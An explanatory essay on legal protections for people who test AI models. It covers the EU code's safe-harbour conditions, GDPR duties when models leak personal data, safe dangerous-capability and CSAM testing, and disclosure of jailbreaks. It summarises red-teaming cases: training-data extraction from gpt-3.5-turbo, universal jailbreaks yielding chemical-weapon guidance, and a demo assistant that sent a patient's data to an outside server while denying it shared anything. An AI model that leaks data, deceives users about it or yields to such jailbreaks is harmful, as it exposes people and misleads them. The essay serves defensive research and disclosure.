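The first condition of the EU code covers only the model's availability, so an evaluator whose agent crashed a charity's website would not have broken that condition. But the charity could still sue, since it has made no promise not to. If a third party sues a researcher who followed IBM's policy, IBM promises to make known that it authorised the research, but this is little help to someone who has damaged that third party's website.

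Developers also make users responsible for their agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what their agents do and require them to supervise the agents and set appropriate limits. OpenAI's business terms also require customers to cover its costs if a third party sues over their use of the service in breach of the agreement, or over an application they built on it. If the charity sued OpenAI, the researcher's university might therefore have to pay OpenAI's legal bill.

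The best way to avoid disrupting a real website is to build a copy and test the agent on that. The researcher should block the agent from every other address, use only accounts she controls, and limit how many actions the agent can take. If the study needs a real website or tool, she needs permission from its owner as well as from the model's developer.

### Suspension by automated systems

Testers can lose access without having disrupted anything. The researcher in the example sends each of 500 requests for help with fraud ten times, a pattern that an abuse-detection system may well flag. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend business customers who break its rules, and to do so without warning where reasonably necessary. Consumers can appeal through its support team, but an appeal may take longer than the study.

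Requests can also fail because a customer has reached a spending cap or increased its traffic too quickly, neither of which is a suspension. Anthropic's error codes identify these causes, so testers should check the code before alleging retaliation.

An automatic block is hard to call retaliation under the EU code if the system had no information that the account was being used for research. The researcher has a better argument for retaliation if staff refuse to restore the account after she has explained the study, even if they are not punishing her for her findings. So she should write to the company as soon as the account stops working and attach her plan.

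Registered accounts make such mistakes less likely. People who test Anthropic's software for its public bounty must use an email address issued through HackerOne and add their HackerOne name to every request, so staff can identify the traffic's source. Members of Anthropic's private jailbreak programme also register through HackerOne. Anthropic doesn't promise to exempt either group from its automated systems. The public bounty also excludes jailbreaks, so a researcher who added her HackerOne name to jailbreak requests would identify herself without gaining the protection of the bounty's safe harbour.

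Researchers without a registered account can email the developer in advance with the account name, dates, expected traffic and general subject of the test. Longpre and colleagues' proposal for a technical safe harbour included a more formal version of this notice. But a developer that knows which account is testing its model could treat that account differently or ask the researcher not to go ahead. The researcher can reduce the first risk by withholding the exact prompts until the run is over and by asking a colleague to repeat a small sample from an ordinary account.

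## Handling users' data, and the tester's own

A researcher who keeps her traffic low and disturbs nobody can still find a stranger's phone number in her results. The second condition of Measure 3.5 covers this. As Samwald and colleagues word it, evaluators must not intentionally access, modify or use "sensitive or confidential user data in violation of Union law". If they do access such data, they must collect only what is necessary, not pass it on, and delete it "as soon as legally feasible".

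### Deliberate access and accidental finds

The condition bans deliberate access and also imposes a duty to clean up, because a model can reveal personal data that nobody asked for. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that developers train models on text scraped from the web, often without the knowledge of the people it describes.

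Safe harbour needs both a ban on seeking out other people's data and a duty to clean up any that appears anyway. Suppose a researcher asks a model for a fake invoice and the output includes a real accountant's home address. She did not seek the address, so the ban doesn't apply, and without the clean-up duty she could post it online and still be protected. The clean-up duty alone would protect anyone who read strangers' chats, as long as they deleted them afterwards.

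Researchers who study whether a model leaks personal data can't claim to have found that data by accident. Their protection depends on the words "in violation of Union law", so they need to know what data protection law allows before they start.

The measure does not define "user data". The accountant may never have used the model, in which case her address is arguably not user data. EU data protection law does not distinguish between users and other people, so it is safer to treat everyone's details alike. "Confidential" data also includes non-personal information, such as unpublished company accounts that an employee pasted into a chatbot. Trade-secret law protects such accounts.

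### The extraction of ChatGPT's training data

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and five universities, spent $200 on requests and recovered more than 10,000 passages that the model had memorised word for word. These included poems, computer code, explicit material and personal information about dozens of people. One output was someone's email signature, with contact details.

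OpenAI kept its training data secret, so the researchers could not compare the outputs with it. Instead they merged several public training sets into nine terabytes of web text and looked for outputs that matched it for at least 50 tokens in a row. They had found that news articles written after one of the largest sets was compiled shared no more than 25 consecutive tokens with it, apart from quotations, so a match of 50 was very unlikely to be a coincidence. They also searched Google by hand for text from 494 outputs. They found 150 of these on the web but only 70 in their own collection, so the automatic check missed more than half.

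To measure personal data, the researchers used pattern matching and a language model to search 15,000 outputs for details such as phone numbers and addresses, then looked up what they found in the collection. They found real personal data that the model had memorised in 16.9% of all the outputs, and in 85.8% of those that appeared to contain personal data. In the rest of those, the model had made up the details, or they were real but missing from the collection. A tester therefore can't tell whether a phone number belongs to anyone just by looking at it.

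Those figures come from an attack designed to extract training data. When the researchers tried a simpler method on the same model, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to copied passages. At that rate, a study with 15,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would contain about 3,000 copied tokens, or at most 60 passages, few of which would contain personal information. This estimate is rough because the model is old and other prompts would give different results, but it suggests that anyone running a large study should plan for finding a few pieces of personal information by accident.

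Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing. Their ethics statement covers warning the developers but does not mention the people whose details they had found, or when they would delete those details.

Two of their checks would also need care under Measure 3.5. Pasting an output into a search engine or asking a hosted language model to label it sends the output to another company. If the output contains personal data, sending it is hard to reconcile with the duty not to disseminate that data. Testers can avoid the problem by running the labelling model on their own computers and searching a collection they have downloaded.

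### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a researcher in the EU stores a model's answer that contains personal data, even if the data was already public. The researcher, or more often her university, is then the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data and is responsible for it. Every controller needs one of six legal bases for using personal data.

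For most testers this will be legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which became final on November 10, set three conditions:

1. The controller or somebody else has a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time.
2. The controller needs the data for that interest, because nothing less intrusive would reasonably work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

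Finding out whether a widely used model leaks phone numbers is plainly a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show, because researchers have to look at the numbers to count them but rarely need to keep them. The outcome of the third test depends largely on safeguards such as encryption and early deletion.

Controllers should make and document this assessment before they start using the data. If a tester didn't expect to receive any, it is too late to do this by the time the phone number appears. The solution is to write a short assessment before every large study, whatever its subject.

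Information about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects has extra protection. A controller relying on a legitimate interest also needs explicit consent, a specific law that allows the use, or evidence that the person clearly made the information public. A tester who receives a stranger's diagnosis will seldom have any of these. She should delete the diagnosis at once and record only that the model produced one.

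#### The research provisions

The GDPR lets scientific researchers store personal data for longer than it otherwise allows, and refuse a request to erase it if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), published as a draft in April, would also let researchers give their work considerable weight when balancing it against other people's interests. This applies to commercial research too.

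Only "genuinely scientific" work qualifies. The draft lists six factors: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can verify, independence, the aim of adding to society's knowledge, and the potential to contribute something new. Work that meets all six is presumed to be scientific. Otherwise, the controller has to justify calling it scientific. In one of the draft's examples, a start-up works with a university to study bias in generative AI. The project qualifies because it has qualified researchers, an ethics review and a peer-reviewed publication.

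Tim Boucher, who tested Midjourney on his own, would have found it harder to qualify for the research provisions. The EDPB would accept proven experience in place of a doctorate, but he would probably have had no ethics board to review his plan. Independent testers can still rely on legitimate interest without the research provisions, but they have less reason to keep personal data and should delete it sooner.

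These rules may change. The consultation on the draft ran until June 25, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026). Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026) explains that the European Commission has also proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR for the first time. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, dated November 27, 2026, welcomes the idea but asks that the definition include exploratory and reproducibility research. This request matters to testers because much of their work is repeating old tests on new models. EU lawmakers have yet to negotiate the final text.

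British law is already broader on this point. It covers research that can reasonably be described as scientific, commercial or not, according to guidance from the privacy regulator, the ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026).

### When a tester has to delete

The duty to delete data "as soon as legally feasible" is stricter than the GDPR's research provisions. Those provisions can allow a researcher to keep data, but they don't make deletion legally infeasible. Someone who archives leaked phone numbers for five years might therefore comply with the GDPR and still lose the developer's promise not to retaliate. She could argue that the condition lets her collect what is "necessary" and that the numbers are necessary for checking her results later, but relying on that argument would be unwise.

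The tester cannot legally delete data that a court has ordered her to preserve. She may also have a duty to keep data as evidence if she expects a lawsuit, a duty that is common in the United States. In either case, she should encrypt the data, stop using it for research, and record why she still has it.

Testers usually don't need to keep personal data to make their work reproducible. Other researchers need the prompts, the model version, the settings and the results, but the names and numbers in the model's answers can usually be removed. If someone may later need to confirm that a model produced a particular phone number, the tester can keep a keyed hash, a scrambled fingerprint of the number made with a secret key. An ordinary hash would not be enough, because anyone could hash every possible phone number and look for the match. A keyed hash may still count as personal data while the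 tester holds the key.

Removing names doesn't always make a record anonymous. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) discusses draft EDPB guidelines under which the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on how each could identify people. A developer that has kept the original conversation can fill in the gaps in a redacted transcript, but ordinary readers can do so only if the tester also publishes a prompt that reliably makes the model produce the missing name. The tester should leave such prompts out of the published record at least until the developer has fixed the leak.

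### Leaks from live services

Conversations leaked from a live service are usually more sensitive than text a model memorised from the web, because users expected them to stay private. In early 2026 an independent security researcher found that Chat & Ask AI, an app with more than 50 million users, had exposed hundreds of millions of private conversations (Knutsson, 2026, *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*). The app's developer, Codeway, had set up its online storage incorrectly. Make Tech Easier's *Think Your AI Chats Are Private?* reports that Codeway fixed the mistake immediately after the researcher told them about it.

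Reporting the leak first was the responsible choice. The coverage also described messages about suicide and drug-making, so somebody had read at least some of them. One or two records are enough to prove a flaw like this. Reading more shows the public how serious the leak was, but that is hard to call necessary when the people who wrote the messages were in distress.

Researchers can often measure a leak without reading the leaked data. In October 2026, the security firm Clarock found more than 6,800 publicly searchable links to conversations with Meta's assistant Muse, according to TWiT.tv's *How Meta Muse's AI Assistant Exposed Sensitive Data* (2026). The links contained the chats' titles, such as "loan-application-draft". Counting and sorting the titles would show the scale of the problem, although some titles are themselves confidential.

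Avoiding strangers' data entirely is better still. Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* describes a demonstration in which researchers built their own medical assistant inside ChatGPT. When a user uploaded lab results, the patient's details went to an outside server while the assistant denied sharing anything. This kind of test works just as well with lab results for an invented patient.

#### Should a tester stop at the first contact?

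IBM has a stricter rule than the EU code, which lets evaluators continue as long as they collect no more data than they need. Once researchers testing IBM's systems have established that a flaw exists, or as soon as they encounter any sensitive data, including personal or financial information or anyone's trade secrets, they must stop the test, notify IBM immediately and disclose the data to no one else. Under the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues drafted in 2024, researchers also had to stop and report.

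Stopping makes sense for a flaw like Codeway's, since the first record proves the flaw and every further record exposes another person. It makes much less sense for a study of what a model has memorised. Nasr and colleagues would have had to stop at the first phone number, even if the model had made it up, and could not have shown that 16.9% of the outputs contained personal data. How often a model leaks data matters a great deal to the people affected.

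A developer's rules could treat two cases differently. Testers who reach another user's account or conversation would stop and report it. Testers who find what looks like memorised training data would pause, tell the developer what kind of data it is, and continue under an agreed limit on how many outputs they examine.

IBM also promises not to treat good-faith security research as a data breach. The GDPR generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. HackerOne advises that the law is unclear on whether a tester's access counts as a breach, and that authorising the research in advance may help, since many privacy laws treat authorised access differently. But a company's statement does not bind the regulator, and the company would also have to find out whether anyone else had used the same flaw.

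### What the developer may do with the results

Measure 3.5 also lets developers access, store or analyse evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. This rules out using the results for advertising or to improve the model on unrelated tasks. Arguably, it also stops a developer from searching an evaluator's test runs for material to use against the evaluator.

The rule still lets the company see the tests. A stricter rule applies before a model's release, when developers need permission to store or analyse what evaluators send and receive. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer that neither logs nor keeps these exchanges unless both sides agree to share them, which suggests the stricter rule is practical. But that developer's staff later received the evaluators' analyses, raw data and test materials, so not logging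 the exchanges kept little from the developer.

#### Why training on the test spoils it

Developers also promise not to train their models on the inputs or outputs of these tests without the evaluator's express permission. A test uses a small sample of questions to estimate how a model would respond to many others. If the model learns those questions, the sample no longer represents the rest.

Suppose a model helps with 100 of 500 prompts about fraud, or 20%. The developer then trains it to refuse those 500. A year later it helps with 5 of them and with 90 of 500 new prompts on the same subjects. The rate on the original prompts is now 1%, but the rate for fraud in general has barely moved, from 20% to 18%. Tests of ability can instead overstate what a model can do. A model trained on the answers to a hacking test will score higher without being any better at hacking.

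Developers can reasonably object to a complete ban on training with an evaluator's prompts. If an outsider finds 100 prompts that get a model to help with fraud, training on them is an obvious way to make the model safer. Requiring the evaluator's permission solves this, because the evaluator can release some prompts for training and keep others for later measurements.

It is less clear whether a developer needs permission to train a separate filter that blocks similar requests. Developers may use the results to reduce risk, and a filter does that. But a filter is usually a model too, and the promise covers "their models" without limiting the term to the model under test. Developers should ask first, and evaluators should mention filters when they give or refuse permission.

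Evaluators will struggle to prove that a developer broke this promise. They could give the model the first half of a test question and see whether it supplies the second, but a failure to do so proves little. Nasr and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo the beginnings of 1,000 long passages that they knew it had memorised, and it completed the next 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5% of cases. Comparing the model's results on old prompts with its results on new ones of the same kind is a better check.

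The promise also can't protect a test that is already public, since any developer may collect the questions the next time it gathers text from the web. The measure may not cover a tester with an ordinary account, so she should check whether the service trains on customers' conversations and switch this off if she can.

### A data plan for the fraud study

The researcher who planned to send 500 prompts to three models, 10 times each, works at a European university and wants to repeat the study next year. The EDPB (2026) notes in a factsheet that researchers have duties from the design of a project to the storage of its data, so she starts preparing before she sends the first request. She writes a one-page assessment of her legitimate interest, gets an ethics review, and asks the university's data protection officer to check both documents.

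She writes 600 prompts, inventing any people or companies in them, and picks 100 at random to hold back. A program on her own computer searches each day's answers for names, addresses and numbers, and she reviews what it flags.

| What she holds | Who can see it | When she deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 prompts she sends | Her team until publication, then everyone | Never |
| The 100 prompts she holds back | She and one colleague | Never, but she uses them next year |
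| Original answers, encrypted | She and one colleague | Within a week of the run, after making redacted copies |
| Personal data that appears to be real | She alone | The day she finds it, unless the law requires her to keep it |
| Redacted answers | Her team, and other researchers on request | After ten years |
| Log of requests, without the text of the answers | Her team | After ten years |

If a tester finds personal data, she sends the developer the request ID and a description such as "home address of a private person". The developer may be able to find the model's answer in its own records, so she doesn't need to keep or send a copy. If the data came from another user's account, she stops the test run.

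She also tells each developer in writing that it may not train any model, including a filter, on her prompts or the answers until she has published. Next year she will run the 500 old prompts and 100 new ones. If a model helps with 1% of the old prompts and 18% of the new ones, its developer has probably trained it on the old ones. A gap of a few percentage points could be chance, because 100 prompts are too few to measure the rate precisely.

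## Tests that could endanger the public

Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to separate from the danger than tests for data leaks or overloads. The third condition of Measure 3.5, which applies to such tests, says in Samwald and colleagues' wording that evaluators must not intentionally use their access for "activities that pose a significant risk to public ...". This can't rule out every attempt to draw out dangerous abilities, because the code requires such attempts elsewhere. Before a model's release, developers and their outside evaluators must draw out its abilities at least as fully as the people likely to misuse it could. They must also check whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks.

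The chapter doesn't define "significant", but it uses the AI Act's definition of "risk", which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Although a tester can't change how severe a nerve agent attack would be, her precautions can make it much less likely that her work contributes to one. Whether she meets the condition therefore depends largely on those precautions.

### Eliciting, keeping and passing on

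When a test gets a model to write a dangerous answer, the public is barely less safe if only a qualified tester and the developer see it. The added risk is even smaller if anyone can get the same answer from a downloadable model. For similar reasons, the code exempts developers from having to secure a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

Keeping a model's dangerous answer creates a risk for as long as the file exists. A thief could copy the file, or a backup program could put it on a server the tester has forgotten about. A collection of answers that an expert has marked for accuracy is especially dangerous, because a thief would not have to work out which ones are right.

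A tester is most likely to break the condition by passing a model's answer on to outsiders or by acting on it, such as by mixing the chemicals to see whether a recipe works or running the model's malware on a network that other people use. Wanting to prove that the model is dangerous would be a poor defence, because the poison or malware does the same damage whatever her reason for making it.

A test that prompts an AI agent for harmful output can also lead the agent to act on it. For example, an agent that writes an attack may also launch it, so the tester has to cut the agent off from real systems before giving it the task.

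### Measuring a danger without creating it

Many tests can replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that takes the same skills. A biologist can ask a model how to rescue a failing culture of a harmless bacterium, and a security researcher can plant a flaw in a toy program and see whether the model finds it. The code's examples include a version of this method, proxy evaluations for classified materials.

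*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes a test that used legal images in place of ones that are illegal to make. A team that includes Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, studies how image models combine concepts. The team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. This preliminary result suggests that filtering the training data may not stop a model from producing abuse images.

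Harmless stand-in questions measure what a model can do, but they don't show whether its safeguards work, because safeguards aren't meant to block harmless questions. To test the safeguards, a researcher has to ask dangerous questions, but she can cap each answer at 50 tokens, which is usually enough to show whether the model has refused.

A researcher can estimate how often a model would answer dangerous questions correctly by multiplying the share it starts to answer by its score on matching stand-in tasks. If the model starts to answer 30 of 600 dangerous questions, or 5%, and gets 80% of the stand-in tasks right, it would answer roughly 24 of the dangerous questions correctly, or 4%. This estimate may be too high, because the real tasks may be harder than the stand-ins and the model may start to answer but leave out the important part. An expert could check the estimate by reading a handful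 of full answers.

Graders need to be experts because laypeople can't tell a working procedure from plausible nonsense. They might raise the alarm over a useless answer or, worse, publish a working one thinking it harmless. The code's suggested qualifications for evaluation teams include a doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field. Graders should never try a procedure to see whether it works. They can read the answers on a computer with no internet connection and record only a score and a short reason.

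Testers can also keep fewer of the model's answers. When developers report their own evaluations to the AI Office, they need to include only five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, unless the office asks for more. An independent evaluator could likewise keep a few encrypted samples and delete the rest once the scores are final. She can keep the request number and a hash of each deleted answer, which would let her confirm later that a copy in the developer's records matches it.

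A published report can give the model version, the subject area, the number of questions and the share that the model answered, while leaving out the answers and the prompts that produced them. Other researchers then can't fully check the result, but the tester can partly solve this by letting a second qualified laboratory repeat the work under the same security rules. Leaving out the dangerous detail also gives the developer less reason to ask for a longer publication delay.

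### Versions with few safeguards

Measure 3.5 also gives evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, and the third condition is hardest to apply to that version. If it is a helpful-only model, eliciting dangerous answers takes no skill, and an evaluator could collect more hazardous text in an afternoon than she would ever need.

The researcher's login is also a hazard, because someone who steals it can put their own questions to the model without needing her files. The weights would be even more valuable to a thief. Under the code, developers should protect unreleased weights from attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Few university departments could keep out such a group, so a developer has good reason to have evaluators work on its premises or on hardware it supplies.

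The safe harbour should still protect an evaluator who asks dangerous questions of a model version that the developer gave her access to for that purpose. It should not protect her if she lends her login to a friend, copies answers to her own laptop against the agreed rules, or uses the model to attack another company's software. If someone steals her login despite her precautions, she has not intentionally endangered anyone. The developer could close the stolen login immediately, but it should then give her a new one.

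Harmless stand-in tasks are particularly useful for testing a helpful-only model. Such a model has few safeguards to test, so an evaluator can use stand-ins for most of her work and ask dangerous questions only to check that the stand-in results are a good guide to how the model answers them.

### Could a developer exclude any study it dislikes?

The term "significant risk" is vague enough to worry researchers, because a developer that wanted to stop a study of biological weapons could call the whole subject a risk to public safety.

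The word "intentionally" protects researchers less than it seems to. It describes how they use their access, and people almost always use a model intentionally. A developer could therefore argue that an evaluator loses protection if she meant to run the test, even if she did not realise it was dangerous. She would reply that the word would then add almost nothing, so she should lose protection only if she at least knew of the danger. Her interpretation is better, but it mainly helps people who misjudge a risk, and a biologist who studies pathogens usually knows how dangerous her material is.

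A stronger argument is that the code's purpose guides the interpretation of every measure, and nobody could assess systemic risk without testing for it. A developer might object by citing the precautionary principle, which is particularly important under the code where data are too scarce for a complete assessment, but researchers get the missing data by testing.

The third condition also concerns activities, so a dangerous subject or an embarrassing result is not enough to break it. The fifth condition covers publication separately and allows a longer delay for findings that would materially increase the risk. A developer should not be able to use the third condition to punish someone who has waited as long as the fifth requires. It would have a better case against someone who posted a full recipe, because readers don't need the recipe to understand the finding.

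Properly read, the condition doesn't let a developer exclude a study just because it dislikes it. But the vague wording still favours the developer in practice, because it can close an evaluator's account first and argue about the wording later. An evaluator can protect herself by getting the developer to approve a written plan that covers the subjects, the graders, the storage and the deletion date.

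Developers could also state the condition more precisely in their own terms, for example: "Evaluators must not knowingly give hazardous outputs to anyone outside the agreed team, use them outside an isolated test environment, or store them less securely than the agreed plan requires. Asking the model for such outputs during an agreed test does not in itself break this condition."

### What a developer cannot permit

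A developer's promise cannot make a crime legal, and prosecutors can bring charges without the developer's consent. US law also requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) once they know about it, so an American developer could not safely promise to keep a tester's images secret, and making the required report would not be retaliation.

The limit matters most for images of child sexual abuse (CSAM). The EU code lists CSAM among the examples that developers should draw on when they look for systemic risks, yet in many countries it is a crime to make or possess such an image, even if AI generated it. A tester may therefore have committed an offence as soon as the model produces the image, whereas the danger of a poison recipe comes mostly from what people do with it later.

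#### The British scheme for authorised testers

The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, warned in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that people who test a model's safeguards could commit an offence if they inadvertently created an illegal image. Someone who wrote a prompt to find out whether the model would produce such an image would struggle to claim that the result was inadvertent. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office accepted that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test for this material.

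The government announced a scheme for authorised testers on November 12, 2025. Its press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The law received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The table shows where the main rules stood in late August, based on the text of the law and the government's factsheet on it, both titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

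| Rule | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of Children Act 1978 | Makes it a crime to make or distribute indecent images of children, including AI-generated ones | In force |
| Sections 72–74 of the 2026 Act | Ban making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child abuse images, with up to five years in prison | Not yet in force |
| Section 99 | Bans making or supplying tools for fake intimate images of people, with up to three years in prison | In force since June 29, 2026 |
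| Section 111 | Lets ministers create a defence for testers they authorise | In force since June 29, 2026, but needs further regulations |

Section 111 protects nobody until ministers write regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. No such regulations are known, so testers should assume they do not yet have the defence.

The planned defence can cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text that gives advice on abusing children, so it would matter for chatbots too. The Act does not limit testing to unreleased models, so an authorised tester could examine a deployed one, although the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* described the tests as taking place before a model's release.

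The list of offences that the defence can cover omits the new one in section 99, which leaves a gap for people who study how easily someone could turn an ordinary model into a tool for making fake nude pictures. A researcher who adapted a model for such a study would have to prove that she took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using it on people without their consent. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation.

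Ministers would also choose the testers, without a vote in Parliament on each one. They could attach conditions, charge fees, withdraw an authorisation and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The Act does not prevent ministers from authorising an independent researcher, but established organisations will probably find it easier to meet the conditions and pay the fees.

Limiting a defence to approved people is a bad way to protect hackers or people who test chatbots for bias. It is easier to justify for tests that produce what an abuser wants, because anyone could claim to be producing it for research. But ministerial approval would protect testers only from prosecution under the listed British laws, so they would still need the developer's promise.

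#### No federal protection in the United States

Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that a federal statute, section 1466A, covers computer-generated images of minors in sexually explicit conduct even when no real child exists, provided the image is legally obscene. Congress added the obscenity requirement because the Supreme Court had struck down an earlier ban on virtual images in 2002. American and British law differ, and Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that British courts would not follow one recent American decision. Researchers who work with colleagues abroad therefore have to check the law in each country.

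The United States has no federal protection for people who test models for such images, as Mithani reported in September 2025. Arkansas law exempts adversarial testing, but this is no defence to a federal charge. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, an industry guide, recommends imitating offenders' real behaviour "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". Testers may find it impossible to do both. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, said testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not.

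Legal uncertainty limits testing for child sexual exploitation material. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children, told Mithani that it would do more of this testing if it knew which parts were legally risky. Its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the images. Anthropic said its in-house experts test for such material, but few companies discuss this work in public.

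Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow federal law that would let companies test their models without fear of prosecution. In a later essay, summarised by Newser, she called for immediate hearings in Congress after the scandal over xAI's Grok. She has also suggested an executive order or a public letter from the Justice Department, similar to its 2022 policy on security research, though the government could withdraw either at any time. Companies could make private agreements with the department, but she doubts this would work on a large scale.

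The main worry about a federal safe harbour is that abusers would pose as safety staff. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn would protect only a company's employees and contractors. This would make abuse harder but shut out independent testers with ordinary accounts. Evaluators under the EU code might qualify if their access agreement counted as a contract. A better law would also let a public body approve independent testers, as Britain plans to do, so that companies were not the only ones able to check their own models.

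Until such protection exists, testers should use stand-ins rather than try to produce illegal images. If one appears anyway, the tester should stop, write down the time and request number, and get legal advice immediately. She should not send the image to the developer as proof, because sending it may be a separate offence. Deleting it can also cause problems if the police later need it as evidence.

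#### Weapons and export controls

The law is usually less strict about dangerous text than about abuse images, but a tester who has harmed nobody can still break it. In Britain, collecting or possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be a crime. Reasonable excuse is a defence, and it can include academic research. A tester who relies on this defence will want a dated research plan and an ethics review to show what she was doing.

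Export controls restrict sending some technical information abroad, and an email can count as an export. Under US rules, even showing controlled information to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory may require a licence. Already public information is generally exempt, but a tester may not know whether a model has repeated a textbook or worked out something new. International teams can reduce the problem by keeping the model's answers in one country and sharing only the scores. Participants in private biology bounties should take the same care, because a developer's permission to attack its model does not authorise exports.

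## Reporting a finding without threatening anyone

A researcher who has tested a model within the rules can still lose her protection by how she reports the results, including how she words the report. Measure 3.5 of the EU code protects evaluators only if they follow the developer's disclosure procedure and do not use their findings to threaten anyone.

### Where to send the report

Few AI companies explain where outsiders should report flaws in a model's behaviour. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) classified 264 AI vendors by their disclosure policies. Only 46 acknowledged AI vulnerabilities in their programmes and took steps to encourage reports.

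Most large developers exclude model behaviour from their security programmes, so a security team may close a jailbreak report as out of scope. OpenAI, for example, asks people to report such flaws through dedicated channels.

| Developer | Where to report model behaviour |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A mailbox for model safety, a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, and a HackerOne programme for cyberattack jailbreaks in Fable 5 |
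| OpenAI | A feedback form, or the Safety Bug Bounty for the flaws it accepts |
| Google | A "thumbs-down" button or a legal complaint form inside the product |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | A safety mailbox |

Some AI companies' reporting channels work badly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they tried Google's and found no way to describe a method of attack, as opposed to a single bad answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

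They suggest that developers may ignore such reports because a record of a known danger could later help somebody sue them for negligence. That is plausible, but an outsider couldn't tell this motive apart from a developer having too many reports to answer. They also slightly overstate the problem when they write that nobody outside a bounty programme can safely report a jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a public form for reporting jailbreaks related to biological weapons.

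If nobody answers the researcher's email, she should try a second channel at the same company. She should also keep any automated reply, which helps show when the company learned of the finding.

### How a model flaw differs from a software bug

A model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. An ordinary software bug, by contrast, usually appears every time somebody repeats the same steps, and the company can find the faulty code, correct it and check that the steps no longer trigger the bug.

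Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *FLARE-AI* that users of a hosted model often can't see when the company has changed the version, and may be unable to reproduce a flaw once the company has dealt with it. An outsider's saved records may then be the only public evidence that the flaw existed.

A developer may also have no patch to apply. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is true of a general tendency, such as flattering the user, which the developer may have to train out of the model. It is less true of jailbreaks. Some methods can block a whole class of them using a few examples, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute a similar argument from Google.

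#### Twelve failures in 200 attempts

Suppose the researcher from the fraud study sends 20 of her prompts to a model ten times each. The model helps with the fraud in 12 of the 200 attempts, a failure rate of 6%. Another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different rate, so she should also report a range. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 3.5% to 10%.

The developer can also use the failure rate to decide how many attempts to make. If the true rate is 6%, an engineer who tries ten times has a 54% chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 50 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A reply that the company "could not reproduce the issue" therefore means little unless it includes the number of attempts.

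The same caution applies to reporting that a fix worked. If the developer updates the model and the researcher then sees no failures in 200 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 15,000 failures.

These calculations assume that every attempt is independent and equally likely to fail, which is often wrong. Perhaps the model failed all ten times on one prompt and only twice in total on the other 19. The overall failure rate is still 6%, but the developer has one prompt that reliably reproduces the failure, and the rate for the rest is about 1%. The researcher should therefore report the results for each prompt, including the refusals, because twelve screenshots without the other 188 results show that the model can fail but not how often.

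### What to put in the report

FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting flaws in any AI system. It builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper led by Longpre on how outsiders should disclose flaws. To design the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the large developers.

The existing reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients wanted to know whether a reporter had already published the finding or was about to, since this affects how urgently they must act, but only two forms had a field for this.

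FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including bias and other problems that security programmes turn away. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. A "yes" to the third stops the report and directs the person to the authorities. Only six of up to 30 questions require an answer.

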